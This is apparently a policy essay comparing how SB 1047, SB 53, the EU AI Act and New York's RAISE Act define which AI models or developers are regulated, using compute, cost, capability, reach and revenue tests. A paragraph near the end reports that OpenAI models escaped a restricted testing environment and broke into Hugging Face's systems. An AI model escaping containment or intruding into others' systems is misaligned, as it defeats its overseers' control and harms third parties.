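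Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its early drafts added a test based on expected performance, because the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year and a fixed threshold doesn't account for that. In the California Legislature's text of 8 April, a model was a "covered model", and so subject to the bill's duties, if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or if its compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The measure of performance would be "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading foundation models.

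The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized the second route as covering models with similar expected capabilities, but the full wording still starts from compute. It describes effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), with 2024 as the base year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer in 2027 could match the 2024 model with a sixteenth of the compute, about 6 × 10^24 operations, and the bill would cover the new model.

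Transformer, which was sympathetic to the clause, still called it "a bit of a fudge". It left three practical questions open:

- *Who judges?* The developer would have to decide first whether its model was covered. If the attorney general later disagreed and sued, a court would have to decide what the developer could reasonably have expected.
- *On which benchmarks?* The bill named none. Researchers replace benchmarks as models master them, so the tests in common use in 2028 might be ones that no 2024 model had ever taken. A model could also match the 2024 standard on some tests and miss it on others.
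- *When?* Many of the bill's duties began before training, when a developer could only forecast its scores. A developer whose model turned out better than expected could find that it should have taken precautions months earlier.

Another problem was that the clause compared every future model with one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. In mid-2024 Hooker knew of no such model in use, and in September Commerce found few if any. Developers might therefore have had to estimate how an unreleased model would have scored on tests that did not yet exist.

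### Capability as a way out

The April draft also used capability to exempt models from most of its duties. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability". The draft defined this as the ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. These harms included a weapon that causes mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage, and conduct by the model itself that does as much damage and would be a crime if a person did it.

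A developer could make this determination even before training if it expected the new model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a comparison model and to have no greater general capability. The comparison model had to either plainly lack hazardous capabilities or already have a determination. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake could avoid liability by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it complied with the full duties.

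This would have corrected some over-inclusion, because a developer could show that a large model was harmless. But it also left the decision to the developer, who had the most to gain from it. By June the legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and required "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe. A later California Assembly analysis lists removal of the exemption among a committee's proposed amendments, and the bill that reached the governor did not contain the exemption.

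### From "or" to "and"

The similar-performance clause disappeared first. In the California Legislature's text of 5 June, a model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. The exemption still referred to benchmarks in the definition, although the definition no longer mentioned any.

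In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the big change that severely weakened the bill. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, describes the cost test as a way to exclude small companies' models.

At first, the cost and compute tests covered roughly the same models, since Foley (2024), another law firm, put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million. If the cost was only $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

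The difference would have grown over time. Because the bill counted only the cost of compute, the cost test was in effect a second compute threshold, which would have risen whenever computing got cheaper. The threshold implied by the dropped clause would instead have fallen as algorithms improved. The table shows roughly how each would have changed if $100 million bought 10^26 operations in 2024, computing power per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same performance every nine months. It ignores inflation, although the June text adjusted the $100 million for it.

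| Year | Compute needed to match the 2024 model (April draft) | Compute that $100 million buys (June draft onwards) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 4 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^26 |

Both trends may well slow down or speed up, so the figures for 2030 are only illustrative, but they show a serious weakness in each version. The April draft would have covered a model trained in 2030 on about $54,000 of computing, because the clause fixed the standard of performance at its 2024 level while other developers caught up. University laboratories and small start-ups would have had to comply with a law meant for the largest companies. The later drafts would have covered only larger and larger models, while smaller ones passed the level of performance that had originally worried lawmakers.

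The state agency that was to choose a new compute figure from 2027 could have done little about this, because it could not change the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. It could have raised the compute threshold, but lowering it would have had little effect. If it had cut the figure to 10^25, the law would still not have covered a model trained with that much compute unless the computing cost more than $100 million.

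SB 1047 also set thresholds for fine-tuned models. Under the June text, a fine-tuned model counted as a separate model, rather than a derivative, once fine-tuning took more than 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. The final bill replaced this ratio with fixed amounts. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the two compute thresholds are similar, at 2.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25. For one trained with 10^27, the ratio would have allowed about eight times as much fine-tuning as the fixed threshold before the result counted as a separate model.

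### The veto and the dropped clause

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols, but he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it left out "smaller, specialized models". He also complained that it ignored where people used a system and whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would face strict rules even when it performed basic functions.

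The clause that the legislature dropped in June would have met part of the first objection. If a company in 2026 used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a general model that matched the 2024 standard, the April draft would have covered the model, but the final bill would not have.

Suppose another company uses 5 × 10^23 operations to train a model on DNA and protein sequences, and the model turns out to be good at designing dangerous viruses. It would do very badly on benchmarks of general performance, because it cannot answer a history question or summarize a letter. Neither the April draft nor the final bill would have covered it. The draft's clause could cover small models but not specialized ones, so it would also have missed Newsom's example, which was both small and specialized.

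The executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models would have applied to this second model, at 5 × 10^23. SB 1047 never had an equivalent. Its definition of hazardous capability described the danger well but applied only to models that were already covered. If the legislature had made hazardous capability a third criterion for coverage, any developer might have needed to test for it, and Transformer's objection about the burden on start-ups would have applied in full. A lower compute threshold for models in a few dangerous fields would have burdened developers much less, although it would have needed a better test of which models belong to those fields than the order's "primarily".

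No definition of a model could have addressed Newsom's complaint about use, because the same model can be used for many tasks, such as searching an archive or summarizing hospital notes. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argues that letting companies develop systems unsafely and then restricting their use makes no sense, because nobody could enforce the restrictions. This argument is convincing for a model that anyone can download or that has been stolen, but less so for one that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can watch for misuse and cut customers off.

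Newsom did not say in his veto message how a law should identify small, dangerous models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and has neither a clause covering models with similar performance nor a lower threshold for biology. His objection to SB 1047's scope applies equally to SB 53. But SB 53's duties are much lighter, which suggests that the duties mattered more to his decision than the definition did.

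## Presuming from compute and correcting by decision: the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can correct the AI Act's compute-based presumption by a decision about a particular model. It can bring a dangerous model under the Act even if it used too little compute to meet the threshold, and it can exempt a harmless one that used more. Its AI Office handles most of this work. California officials have neither power under SB 53.

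The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, but did not change how the Act classifies powerful models. The European Commission's consolidated text marks no amendment to Article 51, which covers that classification. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows what the package changed.

### Two categories of model

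The Act's rules for models cover only general-purpose AI models, which it defines by what they can do. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition is a standard in Kaplow's sense, to which the European Commission has added a compute threshold. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. A model's actual capabilities can override this test. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an exceptionally versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP.

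Every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source models lose their exemptions once they are in this category.

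Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is tied specifically to what makes general-purpose models highly capable and if it has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from harm to interests such as public health, security or fundamental rights.

### How a model enters the stricter category

Article 51(1)(a) makes high-impact capabilities the legal test, and another article defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. Later legislation from the Commission is supposed to specify the tools and benchmarks for measuring these capabilities.

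In the meantime, Article 51(2) provides a test that is easier to apply. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's preamble calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes the figure as an initial threshold.

Article 51(1)(b) is for models that the number misses. The Commission may decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the leading models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a law firm's copy of the Act's Annex XIII, lists what the Commission must take into account:

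- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or related figures such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes if the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
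- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives these criteria no weights or minimum scores. Parameters, data and compute describe how the developer made the model, so an efficiently trained model will look ordinary on all of them even if it is very capable. The Commission would then have to rely mainly on benchmarks and autonomy. According to a European Commission FAQ, a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

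### Reach as a reason to designate

The criteria on users allow the Commission to designate a model of ordinary ability because many people depend on it. A model needs no unusual capability to mark down job applications from one ethnic group, and it does far more harm if thousands of employers use it than if one does.

The threshold of 10,000 business users is low for a popular model. It is easier still to reach because it counts every registered business to which the provider has made the model available, whether or not the business uses it. A large cloud company could pass it on the day it adds a small model to its catalogue. But a model that anyone can download anonymously may have no registered users, however many businesses run it. Passing the threshold establishes that a model has a high impact through its reach, which the Commission then weighs alongside the other criteria in deciding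 whether to classify the model.

The Commission also needs the usage data, and the Act does not require a provider to announce that its model has become popular. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), a study for the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It proposes that providers above certain reporting thresholds give the Commission figures on use through apps and programming interfaces. High enough figures would trigger a closer look. The centre's work with outside experts informed the July 2025 guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025), but the guidelines contain no such trigger.

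A provider could also challenge a designation based only on reach. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a biased model of average ability has no such capabilities. The Commission could answer that Article 51(1)(b) expressly allows for an equivalent "impact", and I expect a court would give that word some effect.

The Commission can also regulate widely used services through the Digital Services Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that act. The designation applies to the service and does not determine how the AI Act classifies the models behind it.

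### Notice, argument and answer

Under Article 52, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the main pre-training run. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep tracking its compute in case later training raises the total above that threshold.

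With the notice, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider and asks for benchmark results, or forecast results if the model does not exist yet. It also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools.

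The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft and let the provider respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and the provider's extra duties continue while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

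The way a model enters the category affects both the start of the duties and the provider's chances of getting out:

| Route into the category | Start of the extra duties | Way out under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the condition | Arguments submitted with the notice |
| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |
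| Designation after the provider failed to notify | When the model met the condition, with a possible fine | None stated |

A provider that requests reassessment and loses must wait another six months before it can try again.

### A model at 2 × 10^25 that is no longer advanced

Suppose a company plans in January 2027 to train a general model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at a steady pace over 90 days. That is twice the threshold, so the company notifies the Commission and sends its arguments. It has no model to test yet, so it forecasts the benchmark scores from smaller training runs and shows that the forecast scores are far below those of the leading models.

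The model will pass 10^25 FLOP on day 45. If the Commission accepts the arguments before then, the extra duties never start. If the Commission takes six months to accept them, the company must comply until it does.

The company should have a good case. Under the guidelines, the Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, rather than whether its capabilities reach a fixed level. It also considers benchmark scores and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. An earlier Commission Q&A likewise describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time".

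The threshold does not change automatically. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. If the compute of leading models has grown fourfold a year since the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, as Heim and Koessler's estimate implies, leading models now use about 32 times as much as they did then. A model just above 10^25 FLOP may have been close to the frontier in 2024, but it would now use only a small fraction of the compute of leading models.

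So the presumption becomes less accurate every year. Article 52(2) treats successful rebuttals as exceptions, but under a relative definition they could eventually be justified for most models above an old threshold. The Commission would have to examine each of these models, or companies would comply with duties they could have avoided. The Act empowers the Commission to solve this by raising the threshold.

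The procedure is worse for a model that was advanced when its provider gave notice but has since fallen behind. Providers submit their arguments with the notice, and only providers of designated models have the right to request reassessment. A model classified through the presumption therefore has no express way out once it becomes outdated. However, the European Commission says in its FAQ that it may consider new information after notification and that its decisions may set conditions for a future reassessment, though providers cannot insist on either.

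Updates can also make an old model advanced again. The Commission treats every version a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the company sells the latest version under a new name. If the company in this example wins its exemption and later greatly improves the model through reinforcement learning, it must go back to the Commission.

### A highly capable model at 5 × 10^24

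Another company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, to train a general model that matches the world's best. On the plain wording of the Act, this model is already in the stricter category, because Article 51(1)(a) depends on capability and compute is only one way to establish it. Article 52(1) requires notice whenever a model meets that condition.

The European Commission asks for less in its FAQ, where it says that providers of models below 10^25 FLOP are not expected to notify it or to comply with the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. This is sensible in one way, because a company cannot easily know whether its model matches the most capable ones, some of which competitors have not released. But it means the Act's capability test has no practical effect below the threshold until the Commission designates a model. Only the Court of Justice of the European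 Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Commission's reading does not bind the courts.

Officials first have to find the model, perhaps through its scores on public benchmarks or an alert from the scientific panel. They can also ask for the company's technical documentation, which includes the compute used. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep this documentation unless an open-source exemption applies. Officials would then assess the model under Annex XIII and tell the company their decision.

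The duties start only when the Commission designates the model. If a company offered a model for download in March and the Commission designated it in September, people could have copied it for six months before the company had to assess its systemic risks. A company that thinks the designation was wrong from the start would have to go to court, because the reassessment procedure requires reasons that have arisen since the decision.

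Even so, the EU can reach this model, while California cannot under SB 53. But the EU would probably miss the small virus-designing model that SB 1047 also left out. A model that works only with DNA and protein sequences does not perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so it is not a general-purpose model and the Commission cannot designate it. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this matters only for general-purpose models that can also process them.

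### Presuming capability and rebutting risk

Compute above the threshold creates a presumption about a model's capability, but Article 52(2) lets the provider argue about its risk, which is a different question. A model could match the leading models on every benchmark and pose little danger, or perform much worse and still do harm.

The European Commission reasons that systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present it. A provider can therefore avoid the systemic-risk classification by proving that its model is not among the most advanced. When a provider argues this, the Commission asks whether it has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption".

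According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may also admit that its model is highly capable but argue that it presents no systemic risk "for other reasons". Few such arguments look likely to succeed. The guidelines exclude any argument that relies on safety measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the underlying risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. The 2023 executive order treated safeguards in much the same way.

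A harder case is a leading model whose provider removed everything about dangerous viruses from the training data. The provider can rely on this removal if it counts as one of the model's specific characteristics, but not if it counts as a safety measure. The guidelines support both readings, since they rule out mitigations but list data curation among the facts that bear on capability. Treating the removal as a characteristic seems better, because the model never learned the material and has no such knowledge to unlock, although someone could teach it later.

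The provider would still have to address the other systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. It is hard to imagine a model that matches the best in the world but poses none of these risks. In practice, the provider's rebuttal is therefore likely to be about the model's capability, which is what the law presumes.

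Even if the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model is not among the most advanced, it could later designate the model under Annex XIII because of its reach.

### What the Digital Markets Act suggests

The EU had already combined numerical thresholds, rebuttal and designation in the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates large online platforms. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies with a significant impact on the EU market and an entrenched position, whose services are an important gateway between businesses and consumers. The law presumes that a company meets these criteria if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Most of these figures must hold for three years.

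In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper. ByteDance objected that its market value came mostly from China, that its users also used other social networks, and that TikTok was a challenger to established companies such as Meta. The EU's General Court dismissed its case in *Bytedance v Commission* on 17 July 2024. The court held that ByteDance's global value and TikTok's many European users showed the company's financial strength and its potential to make money from those users. TikTok may have been a challenger when it arrived in 2018, but it had since grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and had held its position after Meta and Google launched rival video services. ByteDance appealed.

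Other companies persuaded the Commission that their services were not gateways. It accepted this at the outset for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, although all three met the numerical thresholds. After investigations lasting about five months, it also accepted this for Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services: Bing, the Edge browser and Microsoft Advertising. Bing had enough users to meet the threshold but was tiny compared with Google Search.

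The Commission also used its power to designate Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, even though it did not meet the threshold for end users. The Commission made the designation in April 2024, after nearly eight months, because iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, was close to the end-user threshold, and locked both groups in.

These cases are relevant because the test in the AI Act guidelines closely follows the one in the Digital Markets Act, which requires a company's arguments to "manifestly call into question" the presumption. Article 52 of the AI Act does not contain that phrase. The ByteDance judgment suggests that a provider will need evidence of its model's current position and cannot just point to stronger rivals. Bing is a more encouraging precedent for the provider of the model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, since both Bing and the model are above a fixed threshold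 but far behind the leader.

The comparison also suggests that rebuttals should succeed more often under the AI Act. Having many users is part of what makes a service a gateway, whereas using a lot of compute may not produce a capable model. If companies could rebut a presumption based on users for seven services, AI providers should be able to rebut one based on compute at least as often, provided that the Commission applies the test in a similar way.

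The timing of the gatekeeper process is poorly suited to AI models. A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply with most of its duties, so it can make its case before they apply, but an AI provider has no such period. Eight months was tolerable for iPadOS because Apple had sold it for years and would keep selling it, but a developer could replace a model in that time. The Commission also knew about iPadOS from the start, because Apple was already a gatekeeper and had to report on its services, whereas it may never have heard of the company behind a capable model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

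### Practice since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

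The Commission has not announced that it has designated any model under the AI Act or accepted any rebuttal. Its statement on the start of enforcement, its guidelines and its FAQs describe both procedures without naming a model that has gone through either. Some unofficial websites say that the Commission has designated models, perhaps because they confuse designation with the automatic classification of models above 10^25 FLOP.

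The public might not learn that the Commission had accepted a rebuttal. Providers submit their notices through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but the enforcement statement does not mention one. Even with a list, a model with a successful rebuttal would be missing from it, and readers could not distinguish it from a model whose provider had never given notice.

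The AI Office has nevertheless begun to treat the two categories differently. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their extra duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. The presumption has evidently been enough to start enforcement without any public dispute about what "most advanced" means.

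The Commission also depends on what companies tell it. In November, several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' declarations. Their open letter, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urges the EU to develop the means to verify claims about compute and test results. A provider that understates either could stay out of the category until somebody noticed.

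Security incidents have dominated enforcement so far. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents and how they had changed their safety practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by early December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

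These investigations may test whether a model has been placed on the EU market, a part of the definition unrelated to compute or capability. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in. The Act covers models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and it generally exempts research and testing before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house. The Commission's FAQ partly supports this, since it counts internal use as placing a model on the market at least when the model is essential to a product or service sold in the EU, or when its use affects the rights of people there. A company could still argue that the Act does not apply to its research model, even if it accepts that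 the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and matches the best in the world.

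## Defining the developer instead of the model

If a law regulated companies instead of models, a developer would find it harder to argue that an unreleased research model falls outside it, because the company would owe the duties whether or not it put the model on the market. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that American law should work this way. The law would apply to a company once it spent enough on AI research, regardless of how much compute any one model used.

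### Why regulate the company?

A developer's models share staff, methods and safeguards, so one failure can affect all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an insider who secretly takes over a company's process for detecting dangerous behaviour in its models. Every later test result would be unreliable. Some dangers don't come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such a theft.

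Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a highly capable model without secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model with it. Each might look acceptable alone, but the stronger model could use the weaker one's information. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also match one large model, even if each is far below a compute threshold.

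A law about companies also has less need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on each new one must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find, and whenever they make a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

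One argument for regulating developers instead of models is based on a comparison with finance. American law regulates many financial institutions according to their size, partly because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines individually because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory. The comparison with finance suits a model that runs on its developer's computers and receives frequent updates. A model that anyone can download is more like the pill, since the developer cannot change the copies people already have.

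Money is also easier for officials to follow than training techniques. Companies already calculate their revenue for tax, and auditors check publicly traded companies' accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier companies and their spending to change more slowly than the models, so lawmakers would need to update the definition less often.

### A billion dollars of research

Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say the figure is only illustrative. The proposal would count much more spending than SB 1047's $100 million test, which counted only the cost of the computing used to train one model. They estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems.

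This test still requires a judgment about capability. Research counts only if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to a typical person's. A company can judge the aim of its research before it has a model to test. But ordinary accounts do not separate spending on this research from other research spending. A carmaker would have to decide whether its self-driving software counts, and a search company would have to divide up the salaries of engineers who work on several products. Revenue is easier to check but is a weaker sign that a company is building powerful AI.

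### What California's advisers recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, advises lawmakers to start from a law's purpose when deciding what it should cover. To protect start-ups, they could exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. To prevent the misuse of a dangerous skill, they could test models for that skill. To limit disruption across society, they could look at how widely people use a model.

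The report then considers when a developer can know the relevant figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. It warns that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may do nothing, as happened under an earlier AI rule in New York. Revenue does well on these criteria because a company knows last year's figure before it starts training, and outsiders can often check it. The report nevertheless advises against using general measures of company size.

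| Type of threshold | Example | *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff, revenue or research spending | General measures of size are "generally undesirable" | First choice, preferably based on spending on AI |
| Cost | Compute or money used to train a model | Not alone; compute may work as a first filter | A weakening proxy, but acceptable as an intermediate step |
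| Model | Score on a test of dangerous capability | Promising, once people agree on which tests to trust | Use with caution, because the dangers are still poorly understood |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may lack the data | No proposal |

The report gives two reasons for its advice on company size. Small developers can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small if lawmakers count employees. A size test can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. In its comments on a draft, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, agreed that compute thresholds combined with other measures were preferable for now.

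However, the report warns about "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test counts only spending on general AI, so it would leave out the company that is merely experimenting. It would also cover a laboratory with few employees and a large research budget. Much of the report's criticism therefore applies to a test based on revenue but not to their proposal.

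The two works differ more over capability tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies have a reason not to run a test if a dangerous result would bring them under the law. Covering companies based on their spending removes that reason. This is probably their best argument, because the public currently depends on developers to find out what their models can do.

### Revenue as a second filter in SB 53

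California uses a revenue test, the kind of measure its advisers had warned about, but only for developers that first meet a compute test. Under the text in AGORA, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. All their revenue counts, including revenue from businesses such as groceries or advertising.

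Most of the law's duties depend on this test. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and let employees report dangers anonymously within the company. The test also determines which developers the state can fine for breaking the law's transparency rules. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents too, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so.

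An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among the September amendments. Under the higher threshold, a frontier developer with revenue of $300 million would no longer need a safety framework. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

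SB 53 uses compute to identify models that may be dangerous. It uses revenue, which doesn't measure danger, to identify companies that can afford the paperwork. The statute calls for the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" developers. This fits the advisers' principle that a threshold should match its purpose. The compute test also excludes most companies that are only experimenting with AI, since few experiments need 10^26 operations. But revenue is an imperfect measure of resources, because a company can have plenty of money before it has any customers.

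### New York's change of mind

New York's first definition of a frontier model was based partly on training cost. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and smaller models distilled from them at a computing cost above $5 million.

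The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Any company whose model met the first definition of a frontier model had already spent that much. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have made a frontier model, but it would have owed no duties until it had made about 17 of them. The distillation rule therefore mainly covered the smaller models of companies that were already large developers. SB 53 leaves those models out if they fall below its compute threshold. The New York rule would still have missed a small model that a leading company trained without distillation.

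The act counted only the cost of the "final training run", whereas an earlier New York State Senate draft had counted the computing used in training generally. Under the act, a company that spent $60 million on failed attempts and $90 million on the successful run would stay below the threshold, despite spending $150 million in total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that counting only end-to-end training lets developers hide much of their work.

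Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to replace its spending test with California's revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the cost test and the distillation rule, and adopts SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. It also lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law is broader in one respect, because it can cover models that cost less than $100 million to train.

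New York also went further than California in regulating the company itself. A large frontier developer must name its main owners in a statement filed with a new state office, renew the statement every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

Federal proposals also focus on companies. A House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, proposes an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

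### Three developers

Three hypothetical companies illustrate how much depends on the choice of measure. The first is a retailer with $40 billion in revenue. It spends $300 million a year on AI research and trains a mediocre general model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations and $85 million of computing. The second is a start-up with $20 million in revenue. It distils another company's frontier model using 4 × 10^25 operations and $30 million of computing, and its model matches the best in the world. The third is a new laboratory with no revenue and $3 billion from investors. In its first year it spends $1.5 billion on research and trains a leading model using 5 × 10^26 operations and $350 million of computing.

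| Developer | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first signed | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer with a modest model | All duties | No duties | Not covered |
| Start-up with a strong model | No duties | No duties | Not covered |
| New laboratory with no revenue | Lighter duties only | All duties | Covered |

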